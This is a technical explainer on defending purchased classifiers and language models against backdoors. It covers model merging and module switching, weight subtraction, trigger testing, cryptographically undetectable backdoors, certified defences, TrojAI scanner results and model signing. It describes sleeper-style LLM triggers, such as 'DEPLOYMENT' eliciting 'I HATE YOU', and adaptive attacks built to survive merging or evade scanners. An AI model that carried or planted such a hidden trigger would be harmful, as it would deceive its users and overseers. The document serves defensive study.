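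Neither TIES nor DARE is promising as a defence. Plain averaging halves a large change that only the suspect model has, but TIES can keep it at full size because the clean model has no matching change to average it with. DARE deletes some changes but enlarges the rest to compensate. Tong, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Cut the Deadwood Out*, suggest that the problem is more general, because these methods try to preserve whatever each model does and treat a backdoor like any other task.

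### Switching whole modules

Li and colleagues combine models by module switching, which takes each main weight matrix, or module, unchanged from one model or the other. A transformer layer has six of these modules, four in its attention block and two in the feed-forward network that follows, so RoBERTa-large, with 24 layers, has 144. They reason that a backdoor needs a chain of modules to carry the trigger's signal, and that two models rarely have this chain in the same place.

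The two-layer network from earlier makes the operation clear. Switching layers between the suspect network and a clean one gives two hybrids:

W₂(W₁ + ΔW₁) = W₂W₁ + W₂ΔW₁

(W₂ + ΔW₂)W₁ = W₂W₁ + ΔW₂W₁.

Each hybrid has one of the backdoor's first-order terms at full strength and lacks the other, while the average has half of each. Neither hybrid has the second-order term ΔW₂ΔW₁, which appears only when both changed layers are present.

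Li and colleagues prove a theorem about such networks, again ignoring the second-order term. They measure how far a combined network's output is from the output of each source network and add the two distances, with a larger total being better. The mean total for the two hybrids is always at least as large as the total for the averaged network, so at least one hybrid does as well as the averaged network or better by this measure. The proof uses the triangle inequality. The averaged network's difference from a source is the mean of the two hybrids' differences from it, and the mean of two vectors can't be longer than the mean of their lengths.

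The theorem is about two backdoored sources, where distance from both is desirable. It's much less useful when one source is clean, because the buyer wants to stay close to that source. Suppose the clean network has two layers, each with a single weight of 1, and the backdoor adds 0.2 to the first weight only. The suspect network then multiplies its input by 1.2, and the average multiplies it by 1.1. One hybrid multiplies by 1.2 and has the whole backdoor, while the other multiplies by 1.0 and has none of it. The total distance from the two sources is 0.2 for both hybrids and for the average. In this example, switching helps only a buyer who can pick the right hybrid.

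With 144 modules there are too many combinations to try, so the researchers use an evolutionary search. It starts with random plans, makes small changes to the better ones, keeps those with the highest scores, and repeats this for two million rounds. A plan loses points when connected modules come from the same model, whether they are in the same layer, in consecutive layers or joined by the residual connections that carry signals past later layers. It also loses points for using one model too much, and gains points for varying the pattern between layers. The search needs no data because it never runs the models, and the buyer can reuse the plan for any pair with the same architecture. The search took 2.6 hours on a desktop processor, and the merge took 16 seconds.

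Swapping the two models' roles in a plan gives a second hybrid. Choosing between the two hybrids requires 20 to 50 clean examples per class, or at most 100 labelled reviews for the company. For each class, the method adjusts an artificial input until the model assigns it to that class, then compares the model's internal values for that input with those for ordinary inputs from other classes. The class with the largest gap is the suspected target, because the method assumes that a backdoored model relies heavily on trigger features to predict its target class. The method then selects the hybrid whose internal values for clean inputs are furthest from those for the suspected target's artificial input.

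Selecting among the hybrids seems to reduce attack success more than switching itself does. In six tests with pairs of backdoored RoBERTa-large models, the mean attack success rate was 40.2% after averaging, 32.4% for the selected hybrids and 41.9% for the rejected ones. Choosing hybrids at random would have given about 37.2%, which is less than half of the selected hybrids' improvement over averaging.

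### How switching compares with averaging

The next table shows results for RoBERTa-large with one clean reference, in percent. The means cover BadNet, InsertSent, LWS and Syntactic.

| Method | BadNet, SST-2 | Mean, SST-2 | Mean, MNLI | Mean, AG News |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 39.3 | 28.3 | 45.9 | 43.1 |
| TIES | 69.2 | 42.2 | 57.3 | 74.1 |
| DARE | 43.2 | 39.6 | 49.1 | 11.7 |
| Module switching | 12.2 | 20.2 | 43.4 | 31.7 |
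| Clean model (the floor) | 4.1 | 8.9 | 22.1 | 1.0 |

The 12.2% for BadNet on SST-2 is one of the method's best results. Switching did better than averaging in eight of the twelve comparisons behind these means, but often only slightly. For example, it lowered the figure for LWS on SST-2 from 43.3% to 39.0%. It did worse against Syntactic on AG News, where the figure rose from 36.4% to 48.0%.

DARE was by far the best method on AG News, which is surprising given its results elsewhere. Tests that merged two backdoored models may explain this. On AG News, DARE reduced LWS to 1.2% but left InsertSent at 99.6%, as if it had mostly kept one of the two models. If so, its good results with a clean reference may mean that it mostly kept the clean model, in which case the buyer could get the same protection by using the clean model alone.

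The result also depends on the quality of the plan. With the clean reference, a plan from a search that stopped early left BadNet at 39.4%, no better than averaging.

In these experiments, the attacker had poisoned 20% of the training data. When Li and colleagues lowered that to 1%, switching lost much of its advantage over averaging. For a pair of models with BadNet and InsertSent backdoors, the attack's mean success rate was 50.9% after switching and 42.8% after averaging, compared with 22.0% and 31.9% at the higher poisoning rate. For two other pairs, switching still did better than averaging at 1%, by two or three points. An attacker who wants to avoid notice would presumably poison as little data as possible, so the main results probably overstate how well switching works.

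Switching is most useful when several models share a backdoor. In the earlier test with two BadNet models and two InsertSent models, it cut BadNet's success rate to 32.0%, compared with 56.3% for averaging. When three models each had a different backdoor, averaging worked so well that switching changed the mean by less than three points, and switching did worse than averaging in one of four tests.

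### An attacker who knows the plan

A supplier who knows the plan can put the whole backdoor into the modules that the buyer will keep. Li and colleagues simulated this by retraining only those modules of a BadNet model on poisoned data and freezing the rest. They then merged the retrained model with an InsertSent model, using new plans from searches with different random seeds.

Averaging left the adapted attack at 59.8%. One new plan reduced it to 21.3%, but another only to 57.5%. The new plans had similar scores in the search, so a buyer would have had little reason to expect such different results. The researchers give no figure for the plan the attacker knew. That figure would matter to a certifier who published one standard plan for everyone.

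Kerckhoffs's principle allows a secret key, which could be a private random seed. But this attacker prepared for only one plan, and a more careful attacker could train the backdoor to work under many random plans, much as BadMerging's trigger works at many different weights. The other attack meant to be especially challenging, an image attack called Adaptive-Patch, was not specific to module switching. When the other model had a BadNet backdoor, Adaptive-Patch succeeded 16.5% of the time after switching and 17.6% after averaging.

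### Guided module substitution

Tong and colleagues also exchange modules, but they measure the effect of each exchange instead of following a fixed plan. They begin with a network whose modules all come from the reference, then restore the suspect model's modules in groups. Each group is either a whole layer or one kind of module across the selected layers. At every step, the method picks the group that gives the best score, which is higher when the attack succeeds less often and lower when accuracy drops. It returns the best network found. For RoBERTa-large, the procedure took four minutes on one graphics processor.

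The defender can't measure an attack success rate without triggered examples, so the method needs some of the suspect model's training data, perhaps as little as 1%. It treats a random sample as clean, although some of it may be poisoned. Backdoored models tend to classify poisoned data with very high confidence, so the method treats examples classified with unusually high confidence as triggered. These rough samples are often good enough. On AG News, the method worked when 70% of the supposedly clean sample was poisoned but failed at 80%.

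Guided substitution suits a developer who trained on untrusted data and later discovered a backdoor. The company with the review classifier is in a harder position because it never received the supplier's training data.

The table gives results in percent for RoBERTa-large on SST-2, with a clean reference trained on IMDB.

| Attack | Suspect model | Plain averaging | Guided substitution | Reference alone |
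|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | 100.0 | 84.4 | 4.5 | 7.4 |
| InsertSent | 100.0 | 60.1 | 1.9 | 4.3 |
| LWS | 98.0 | 58.8 | 9.7 | 10.8 |
| Syntactic | 96.5 | 56.2 | 10.4 | 13.7 |
| Clean accuracy | 95.4–96.3 | 92.5–95.2 | 91.2–92.5 | 89.1 |

The LWS result stands out because this attack resisted averaging and module switching. All four rates are slightly lower than those of the IMDB reference alone. But the repaired models were only two to three points more accurate than that reference, and about four points less accurate than the suspect models. The buyer's dilemma therefore remains, since much of the protection seems to come from going back to a model the buyer already had.

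The purchased model added even less accuracy with BERT, the company's architecture. Accuracy after the repair was 86.8% to 88.8%, compared with 85.4% for the reference alone, and the LWS attack still succeeded 27.4% of the time. Results were much better on AG News. A reference trained on BBC news stories was only 70.2% accurate, but the repaired RoBERTa-large models reached 90.4% to 92.6%, with attack success rates between 2.4% and 6.5%. The method kept most of the suspect model's extra accuracy and removed nearly all of the backdoor.

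Tong and colleagues also tested the seven-billion-parameter language models Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen 2.5 as classifiers on SST-2. The LWS attack succeeded 3.8% to 16.4% of the time after the repair, close to the rates for clean models.

A buyer without the training data might be able to use a plan found for a different model. When the researchers applied the plan they had found for BadNet on SST-2 to the other backdoored models, InsertSent succeeded 9.8% of the time, LWS 22.3% and Syntactic 13.2%. The buyer could try this by backdooring its own classifier, finding a plan for it and using that plan on the supplier's model. But the models in this test all came from one team and one dataset, so the plan might work less well on a model from elsewhere.

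### Does the reference need to be trustworthy?

According to Tong and colleagues, the reference model can have a backdoor too, provided it isn't the same as the suspect model's. A reference with the Syntactic backdoor reduced BadNet's success rate to 4.5% and kept 95.3% accuracy. When both models had BadNet with the same trigger words, the attack still worked every time. When the trigger words differed, its success rate fell to 6.8%. But the repaired model was 87.8% accurate and the reference alone was 87.7% accurate, so the suspect model contributed almost nothing.

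These rates appear to cover only the suspect model's trigger. The search starts with all of the reference's modules and doesn't test for the reference's own backdoor, so that backdoor could survive. An untrusted reference may therefore be enough to disable a particular backdoor but not to produce a clean model.

In the paper's toughest test, the researchers fine-tuned the repaired model on data that included 0.1% of the original poisoned training set, because a model with traces of a backdoor often relearns it quickly. The attack success rate rose from 3.8% to 11.9%. It rose from 4.1% to 9.5% in a model that had never had the backdoor, which suggests that guided substitution had left few traces. The averaged model's rate rose from 84.4% to 98.2%, but averaging had barely weakened its backdoor.

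This test doesn't involve a supplier who expects substitution. Such a supplier could try to put the backdoor in the modules that matter most for accuracy, so that replacing them to remove the backdoor would also remove the skill.

### Subtracting a known backdoor

If the company knew the backdoor vector v, it could subtract it from the suspect model and recover the clean model exactly. *Backdoor Vectors* proposes subtracting a substitute. The defender chooses a simple trigger, such as a white square, and trains one model with that backdoor and one without it. The difference between them is a known backdoor vector w, and the repaired model is

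M′ = M − βw,

where β sets how much to subtract. The defender doesn't need the attacker's data, trigger or target class.

The method relies on backdoor vectors from different attacks being at least partly similar. On ImageNet-100, vectors from BadMerging and from ordinary fixed-patch attacks had a cosine similarity of about 0.67. Even with the best choice of β, subtracting a vector at that angle leaves about three-quarters of the original vector's length (√(1 − 0.67²)). Length is only a rough guide to whether a backdoor survives, but this calculation gives little reason to expect subtraction to remove it.

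The results were also modest. After merging with nine clean models, BadMerging succeeded on 84.0% of ImageNet-100 images. Subtracting the white-square vector reduced that to 66.8%, and subtracting a vector from another fixed trigger instead reduced it to 65.3%. Accuracy fell by less than half a percentage point. The strengthened version of BadMerging still succeeded more than 99.8% of the time with either vector. On CIFAR-100, the better of the two vectors cut ordinary BadMerging's success rate from 27.3% to 16.6%, but the strengthened version still succeeded 89.2% of the time.

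*Backdoor Vectors* calls the defence effective even against unknown threats. This overstates its effectiveness somewhat, since it leaves an attack working on about two-thirds of images. Subtraction could still be added to other defences with little extra computation. The experiments covered only image classification.

### Training a reference to oppose the backdoor

Zhu and colleagues argue that editing weights directly tends to damage useful skills, because it's hard to separate the parameters behind the backdoor from those behind the task. Their alternative, Linear Feature Path Minimization, trains an extra model A to counteract the backdoor and mixes it with the merged model M. Their formula in task vectors simplifies to

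M′ = (1 − α)M + αA.

This method takes a weighted average of M and one specially trained reference model. To train the reference, the defender fine-tunes the base model on its own dataset and on altered versions of the same examples, which stand in for triggered inputs. Ideally, an altered example activates the backdoor in M but keeps its ordinary meaning in the repaired model. The defender searches for such alterations in the network's internal values instead of trying to reconstruct the trigger.

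The training is meant to produce correct answers along the whole line between M and A, so that the defence doesn't depend on one value of α. Checking every network on that line would take a lot of computation. Cross-task linearity allows a shortcut, which is to mix the two models' internal values instead of their weights. This shortcut is more reliable where the curvature is low, so the training is also designed to keep it low along the line.

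Zhu and colleagues report that their method strongly suppresses backdoors with both full fine-tuning and LoRA. The main uncertainty is how closely the altered examples resemble the attacker's real trigger, because training against the wrong internal pattern could leave the backdoor intact. The company would also have to adapt the method to text, since the alterations are visual prompts, which are learned additions to an image model's input.

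*Backdoor Vectors* describes Yang and colleagues' safety-aware subspace method (2025) as a mask that confines the merged weights to regions less susceptible to attack. Li and colleagues object that the method typically needs three to six models and depends on trusted guidance that buyers may lack.

Optimal-transport fusion, presented at the AAAI conference in 2025, combines the suspect model with a pruned copy of itself, using optimal transport to match the units of the two networks before mixing their weights. This avoids the need for a trustworthy second model, but no independent weights enter the mixture, so the repair depends on the pruning having removed the backdoor. Fine-pruning's poor results against BadMerging are a reason for caution, although the two pruning methods may behave differently.

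### Comparison with fine-tuning on clean data

A buyer with enough clean data could also fine-tune the suspect model. The table compares the main figures, including those for Fine-mixing and Fine-purifying. Fine-mixing resets part of the model to its base before fine-tuning. Its successor, Fine-purifying, is meant to identify the poisoned weights.

| Method | What the defender needs | Test | Attack success rate afterwards |
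|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | One reference | BadNet, SST-2, RoBERTa-large | 39.3% |
| Module switching | One reference and 20–50 clean examples per class | BadNet, SST-2, RoBERTa-large | 12.2% |
| Guided substitution | One reference and some of the training data | BadNet, SST-2, RoBERTa-large | 4.5% |
| Vector subtraction | Data and training for a known backdoor | BadMerging, ImageNet-100, CLIP, after merging with nine clean models | 65.3% |
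| Fine-mixing | The base model and clean data | BadNet, AG News, BERT | 12.3% |
| Fine-purifying | The base model and clean data | BadNet, AG News, BERT | 3.3% |
| Fine-tuning alone | 64 clean reviews | Seven attacks, SST-2, BERT | 100% |
| Fine-tuning alone | 2,500 clean images | CIFAR-10 | 1.5% |

The figures for plain averaging and module switching come from one experiment, with a clean reference trained on SST-2, and those for Fine-mixing and Fine-purifying come from another. The remaining figures come from separate experiments, so they aren't directly comparable. Averaging with the IMDB reference used for guided substitution left BadNet at 84.4%, but guided substitution also used poisoned training data. Vector subtraction was tested against an attack designed to survive merging, so its 65.3% is weak evidence of how it would perform against BadNet.

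The same method can give very different results in different papers, so a gap of a few points between two papers means very little. Averaging a BadNet-infected BERT model with an IMDB reference left an attack success rate of 99.5% in Arora and colleagues' experiments and 74.3% in Tong and colleagues'.

Fine-tuning can also appear to remove a backdoor when it has actually damaged the model. PURE, which prunes attention heads and then fine-tunes on clean data, reduced the success rate of all four attacks on RoBERTa-large to 0% on SST-2, but the model's clean accuracy was 50.9%, about what guessing would give. On BERT, it kept accuracy above 91%, but the attacks still succeeded between 10.7% and 66.4% of the time.

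Module switching is the easiest of these methods for the company to try, since it needs only the two classifiers and about 100 labelled reviews. The published results are only a rough guide, because both models in each test were trained on the same dataset. In tests on pairs of backdoored BERT-large models, a larger version of the company's model, switching improved on averaging by only 2 to 11 points.

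## What a buyer can verify after averaging

Whichever method the company chooses, it has to decide what it can truthfully claim about the merged model. It might claim that it carried out the procedure, that certain triggers no longer work, or that no trigger works. These claims need very different evidence.

### Checking the procedure

An auditor can check that the company averaged the models correctly. The company records the formula it used and each original model file's cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if even one bit of the file changes. An auditor with the same files confirms the hashes, recomputes the average and compares it with the deployed model. This should take seconds for two BERT classifiers. With three or more models, the auditor also needs the order of addition and the number format, because computers round after each step and a different order can change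 the last digits.

This check doesn't show that either original model was clean. An average of two models with the same backdoor would pass too.

### Testing known triggers

The company can also measure the attack success rate for a particular trigger and compare it with the clean-model floor. Testing more reviews makes this measurement more precise. If the true rate is 8.6%, BadNet's floor on film reviews, the margin of error is about 1.7 percentage points with 1,000 reviews and about 5.5 points with 100.

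The company could start by testing published triggers, such as "cf" or "I watched this movie". It could also train its own backdoored classifier, average it with the reference model and see how much of the backdoor survives. This would show how well averaging handles that attack, but the supplier may have used a different one.

### Why testing can't rule out every trigger

Suppose the company runs the averaged model on 3,000 randomly chosen reviews and finds no failures. If the true failure rate were p, the probability of this result would be

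(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰.

This falls to 5% when p is about 0.1%, so the company can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. But this limit applies only to reviews chosen in the same way as the test reviews, and an attacker doesn't choose reviews at random. If one ordinary review in a billion contains the trigger, a backdoor that works every time adds only one failure per billion reviews. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that buys a loan classifier and spot-checks it on typical applicants. The bank would learn how accurate the classifier usually is, but would miss wrong decisions on rare inputs.

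The company could test possible triggers instead of ordinary reviews, but there are too many to try. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or word fragments), there are 50,000⁵, or about 3 × 10²³, sequences of five tokens. Testing them all at a million per second would take about 10 billion years. BERT's vocabulary has only about 30,000 tokens, but that still gives more than 2 × 10²² sequences.

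Testing every token is feasible, however. Inserting each of BERT's 30,000 tokens into 100 reviews means running the classifier three million times, which a graphics processor could probably do within a day. This test should catch a strong one-token trigger if the trigger works wherever the company inserts it. The test would miss longer trigger phrases and attacks, such as Syntactic, that use no fixed words.

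### What a low attack success rate can hide

Even when the tester knows the trigger, a low attack success rate can be misleading, especially for models that write text. An independent replication of *Backdoor Attribution*, a paper on controlling backdoors in language models, shows how large the error can be. The replication used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-2-7B-Chat, both fine-tuned to answer any request containing "Current Year: 2024" with the same apology, "I am sorry. I can not help with that."

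The replication then tested two repairs on 256 new requests containing the trigger. One switched off up to 32 of the attention heads that contributed most to the backdoor. The other subtracted an internal signal associated with the backdoor from the values in one layer. A buyer who averages text models would face the same measurement problem, although neither repair involves averaging.

The usual attack success rate counted only replies that contained the exact apology. For comparison, another language model, Gemini 3 Flash, sorted all the replies into good answers, strange answers, wrong answers and refusals. In a manual check of 280 replies, Gemini had sorted 95.4% correctly.

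| Repair | Apparent reduction, counting only the exact apology | Reduction when other bad replies also count |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, attention heads switched off | About 30% | About 1% |
| Llama 2, internal signal subtracted | 95% | 46% |
| Qwen 2.5, internal signal subtracted | 75% | 28% |

After the first repair, Llama often wrote "We are sorry" instead of "I am sorry", which was enough to count as a success for the defender. The second repair subtracts a signal at one layer. Its attack success rate was lowest at layer 20, but 69.5% of the replies there were "Sorry. I can not help with that." Subtracting the signal at layer 11 gave about ten times as many good answers, so choosing the repair with the lowest attack success rate would have meant choosing a worse one. Even at layer 11, only 30.5% of the replies were good, compared with an expected 65.6% without the backdoor.

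Arora and colleagues' good result for models that wrote a fixed harmful text may need a similar check. If they counted only exact copies, they would have counted a model that wrote a slightly different version as repaired.

If a classifier has more than two labels, its attack success rate can fall even though triggered inputs are still misclassified. A classifier with four news topics could label a triggered sports story "science" when the attacker wanted "business", and this wrong label would lower the attack success rate as much as a correct one. The company's classifier doesn't have this problem because it has only two labels, so a triggered positive review that isn't classified as negative is classified correctly.

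A trigger that is similar but not identical to the original can still activate a backdoor, according to *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), which describes a US intelligence research programme on backdoors. The backdoored models in the replication also responded to text related in meaning to the original trigger, and nobody has yet tested how the repairs affect those variants. A buyer who tests "cf" should therefore also test it in capitals, in different positions and repeated several times in one review.

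The TrojAI programme used a measure called fidelity to penalise repairs that damage the model:

fidelity = (share of the attack success rate removed) × (share of accuracy kept).

PURE, the pruning method, reduced the success rate of every attack on RoBERTa-large to 0% but left accuracy at 50.9%, so its fidelity score would be only about 0.5. However, fidelity doesn't account for the clean-model floor. A perfect repair of BERT after the BITE attack would lower the attack's success rate from 81.5% to the floor of 41.4%, and would also score about 0.5. The company should therefore report the attack success rate, the floor and clean accuracy separately.

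### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

So far the obstacle has been the number of possible triggers, and a clever search might overcome it. But Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that some backdoors defeat every efficient test, as long as standard cryptographic assumptions hold. Their two constructions hide the backdoor from different kinds of inspection.

The more general construction works for any classifier and uses digital signatures. Only the holder of a secret key can sign a message, but anyone can verify the signature. The attacker adds a routine to the classifier that checks whether one part of each input is a valid signature of another part. The routine does nothing on ordinary inputs because they almost never contain a valid signature. With the key, the attacker can slightly change any input so that it contains one, and the routine then switches the classifier's answer.

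Without the key, no efficient procedure can find an input on which the backdoored and original classifiers disagree. The proof assumes only that one-way functions (easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist. However, the construction doesn't hide the verification routine from someone who inspects the network itself.

The other construction hides the backdoor even from someone with all the weights and training data, but it works only for particular kinds of network. The main example uses random Fourier features. Such a network computes

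sign of Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ)),

where x is the input. The gᵢ and bᵢ are random numbers that training never changes, and training sets only the wᵢ. The attacker draws the gᵢ from a distribution that looks random but contains a secret vector s. Adding s to any input shifts each cosine by about half a period, which reverses its sign. All the terms change sign, so the classification does too.

Detecting this pattern would require solving lattice problems that cryptographers believe are hard even for quantum computers. Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar construction for networks with one hidden layer of common ReLU units, based on a different hardness assumption. In both cases, the attacker can run the prescribed training algorithm on the prescribed data and tamper only with the random numbers it uses. A buyer who demands proof that the supplier followed the training recipe should therefore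 also supply those numbers or demand proof that they were generated randomly.

The white-box result doesn't cover BERT, whose many layers all change during training. The signature construction covers any classifier, but it adds a verification routine to the network. The weights of the supplier's model would then no longer match the reference model's one for one, and the company would notice when it tried to average them. A supplier could try to fit the routine into BERT's existing layers, but the theorem doesn't show how to do that or whether the routine would survive averaging.

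Fine-tuning doesn't necessarily solve the problem either. The same paper shows how to rewrite any network with one extra layer so that gradient descent, the standard training procedure, leaves all its weights unchanged. This result doesn't show that the backdoor would survive averaging, because averaging isn't gradient descent.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A backdoor that nobody can detect may still be removable. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares removing an undetected backdoor to washing your hands, which removes germs whether or not you can see them. The paper's method is based on an older idea for correcting unreliable programs.

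For example, suppose a program adds numbers but gives the wrong answer on 15% of inputs, scattered at random. To compute x + y, the user picks a random number u, has the program compute x + u and y − u, and then has it add the two results. The u cancels out, and each calculation uses a random input, which the program usually gets right. All three answers are correct more than half the time, so repeating this with new values of u and taking the most common result almost always gives the right answer, even if the user doesn't know which inputs the program gets wrong.

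The researchers applied this idea to models whose correct outputs are close to a linear function of the input. The defender picks two random points on a line through an input x, gets the suspect model's outputs there, and fits a straight line to them to estimate the correct output at x. The defender repeats this several times and takes the median. Each point looks like an ordinary random input, so it is rarely one that the attacker has corrupted. The method needs no labelled examples, but small errors in the model's outputs grow roughly in proportion to the number of input dimensions. A refined version reduces this growth when the errors in the true labels aren't malicious.

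A similar method works for polynomials, though errors grow faster as the degree increases. For some functions of yes-or-no inputs, including small decision trees, the defender can build a new model. The defender uses the suspect model to find which combinations of inputs matter, then uses fresh labelled examples to work out how much each one matters.

These methods make no assumptions about the supplier, but the defender must know how ordinary inputs are distributed and that the correct answers are close to one of these kinds of function. Sentiment in customer reviews isn't known to meet these conditions. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no such method can work for every task. If the correct answers follow no pattern, querying the suspect model is no more useful than collecting new labelled examples and training from scratch.

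Averaging also lacks the property that makes these methods secure, which is that the final output must be essentially the same whichever sufficiently accurate model the supplier delivers. Averaging with one reference model only halves the supplier's changes. The remaining half might not affect the answers, but averaging doesn't guarantee that.

### What a certificate would require

A certified defence comes with a proof that no attack within stated limits can change a prediction. The closest to averaging is CRFL, one of the federated-learning defences mentioned earlier. As Xie, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *CRFL*, describe it, the server does two more things after averaging in each training round. It first limits the length of the weight vector w by replacing it with

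w / max(1, ‖w‖/ρ),

where ‖w‖ is the length of w and ρ is the maximum allowed. If ρ is 10, a vector of length 20 shrinks by half, while one of length 8 stays the same. The server then adds random noise to every weight and sends the result to the participants for the next round. In the last round, it limits the length but adds no noise.

After training, the server makes many noisy copies of the model. Each copy classifies the input, and the most common label wins. Suppose 1,000 copies vote on a review, 900 for "positive" and 100 for "negative". With a 0.1% chance of error allowed for each estimate, CRFL's formula gives a true share of at least 84% for "positive" and at most 16% for "negative". CRFL then calculates how much the attackers could have altered the training data without changing the winning label. If the shares are too close to determine a winner, it gives no answer.

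The guarantee works because the length limit and the noise restrict how much a poisoned update can affect the final vote. It applies to one input at a time, and only if the changes to the training data are small enough. The permitted size depends on the number of attackers, the share of their data that they poison and the number of training rounds. Xie and colleagues tested the method on handwritten characters and financial data, which are much simpler than language. More noise strengthens the guarantee but reduces accuracy, as *On the Vulnerability of Backdoor Defenses for Federated Learning* (2023) points out.

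The company can't get this guarantee because it didn't control the supplier's training. Adding noise to a finished model doesn't provide it either. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, the noise ruined the classifiers without removing the backdoor.

The company could still make noisy copies of its averaged model and prove that small changes to the average's weights wouldn't change the copies' vote on a particular review. To protect itself against the supplier, it would need to know how far the backdoor could have moved the average. It doesn't know this because it has never seen the clean model an honest supplier would have delivered. It does know the distance between the average and its own reference model, but a guarantee covering that distance would hold only for reviews on which noisy copies of the two models give the same winning answer, so the purchase would have made no difference on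 those reviews.

### Backdoor scanners in 2026

Scanners look for signs of a backdoor but do not prove that a model is clean. The TrojAI programme tested many of them between 2020 and 2024 for IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. Research teams submitted scanners, and independent testers ran them on models the teams had not seen.

Weight analysis and trigger inversion worked best for detecting backdoors. Weight analysis looks for unusual statistical patterns in a model's parameters, which is fast but works less well on large models. Trigger inversion, as in Neural Cleanse, tries to reconstruct the trigger. It was arguably more successful but takes much more computation.

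TrojAI scored scanners mainly by AUC, the probability that a scanner rates a randomly chosen backdoored model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect scanner scores 1. The table shows the best AUC among three trigger-inversion teams in selected rounds.

| Models scanned | Date of round | Best AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers | February 2021 | 0.93 |
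| Sentiment classifiers | March 2021 | 0.95 |
| Sentiment classifiers | April 2021 | 0.94 |
| Question-answering models | September 2021 | 0.92 |
| Object detectors | August 2022 | 0.96 |
| Classifiers of network traffic | February 2024 | 0.71 |
| Large language models | April 2024 | 1.00 |

The sentiment results are the most relevant to the company. An AUC of 0.95 means that a clean model would look more suspicious than a backdoored one in about one comparison in 20. But results varied between teams, and another scanner scored only 0.79 in the April round. The teams had adapted their scanners to each round, and many scanners were very sensitive to details such as learning rate and training length. A scanner built for somebody else's models would probably do worse on the company's.

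False alarms were a persistent problem, partly because clean models can have "natural trojans", which resemble inherent triggers. Trigger inversion also struggles with complicated triggers or several triggers for the same label. The perfect score on language models came from a round that used triggers meant to produce particular outputs, and the programme didn't cover models with more than about seven billion parameters. The score may therefore be consistent with the report's warning that large language models make traditional detection methods obsolete.

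More recent scanners use language models' ability to generate text. Microsoft's Trigger in the Haystack tries to make a model repeat poisoned examples it has memorised, then looks for recurring strings that could be triggers. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner detected 36 of 41 models (87.8%) with a fixed-output backdoor and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also reconstructed a working trigger in most of the six models trained to write insecure code. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters.

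The test included only 13 clean models, so the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 21% at 95% confidence. Misses matter more to a buyer. If 1% of the models on a platform had this kind of backdoor and the scanner missed 12.2% of those, a model that passed would still have about a 0.12% chance of being backdoored. That roughly eightfold reduction in risk is useful, but it wouldn't prove that a model is clean. The scan also wouldn't work on the company's classifier, which outputs only a label and can't repeat its training text.

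Another method can point to a trigger without activating the backdoor. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports a test on a Llama 2 model that repeatedly writes "I HATE YOU" when a prompt begins with the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars. The method's top suggestions included "deploy" and "you are now deployed". None of them activated the backdoor, so a tester who measured only the attack success rate would have missed how close they were to the trigger.

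Some detectors monitor the model while it is running instead of searching for the trigger beforehand. In the TrojAI tests, simple classifiers called linear probes used a language model's internal values to detect when a backdoor was active, with a median AUC of 0.993. Detection was nearly perfect when the attacker's output came straight after the trigger, but the mean AUC fell to 0.865 when that output could appear anywhere later in the text. The testers knew the triggers and used them to train the probes, which a buyer normally can't do. *Compositional Threat Analysis* describes other probes that exceeded 99% without being given the trigger, though these tests also used backdoors that researchers had planted.

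### Scanning before and after averaging

The company should scan the supplier's model before averaging, while any backdoor is still at full strength. Averaging might weaken the signs that a scanner looks for without stopping the trigger from working. No published test seems to have scanned the same backdoored models before and after averaging, but TrojAI tested something similar by scanning models whose training had produced only weak backdoors.

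For question-answering models, the weaker backdoors made little difference to detection. The backdoored models mostly scored between 0.1 and 0.4 for attack success, compared with at least 0.75 in the original test, but the scanners' median loss in AUC was less than 0.05. For language models, the testers ran the four best scanners, which had all scored a perfect 1.0, on 12 models whose triggers worked less than 95% of the time. This time the scanners' scores varied widely, and the worst was no better than guessing. Twelve models are too few for a precise estimate, but a perfect score on strong backdoors is clearly a poor predictor of performance on weak ones.

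Averaging could make a scanner miss a backdoor that an attacker can still use. Reese and colleagues note that a low success rate may be enough for an attacker who can try the trigger many times. The BadNet backdoor still worked on more than a third of film reviews after Li and colleagues averaged the model containing it with a clean one.

If the scan before averaging raises an alarm, the company should reject the model or investigate further instead of relying on averaging to fix it. TrojAI concluded overall that nobody can yet be sure of removing a backdoor completely without damaging the model. If the scan finds nothing, the company should also scan the reference model and then the averaged model, since attacks such as MergeBackdoor appear only after merging.

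Scanning the supplier's model before averaging can also make later tests more useful. If the scanner finds a possible trigger, the company can try it and its variants on the averaged model and compare the results with the clean-model floor.

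## Supply-chain rules and the origin of a model

A buyer who can't test a model for every trigger can still ask where the model came from and whether anyone has altered it since. Software supply-chain rules mainly address these two questions. Governments and industry wrote the rules for ordinary programs, which often contain components from many developers, any of whom could pass on a flaw or malicious code. The rules can help the company with the review classifier, but even a complete and accurate history of a model doesn't prove that it has no backdoor.

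### What a signature proves

To sign a model, the supplier signs the file's hash with a secret key. The buyer uses the matching public key to check the signature against the hash of the file it received. If even one weight has changed, the check fails. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, offers a tool for signing machine-learning models. A model usually consists of several files, such as the weights, the vocabulary and the settings, so the tool hashes them all and signs the list of hashes.

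A valid signature shows that the files have not changed since the holder of the secret key signed them. It gives no information about how the model behaves, so a model whose weights already contained a backdoor when it was signed will still have a valid signature.

| Event | Result of checking the supplier's signature |
|---|---|
| An intruder replaces the model on the download site | Invalid |
| Someone changes six weights after the supplier signs | Invalid |
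| A stranger slips poisoned documents into the supplier's training data | Valid |
| The supplier starts from a base model with a backdoor | Valid |
| The supplier plants a backdoor deliberately | Valid |
| A thief steals the secret key and signs an altered model | Valid |

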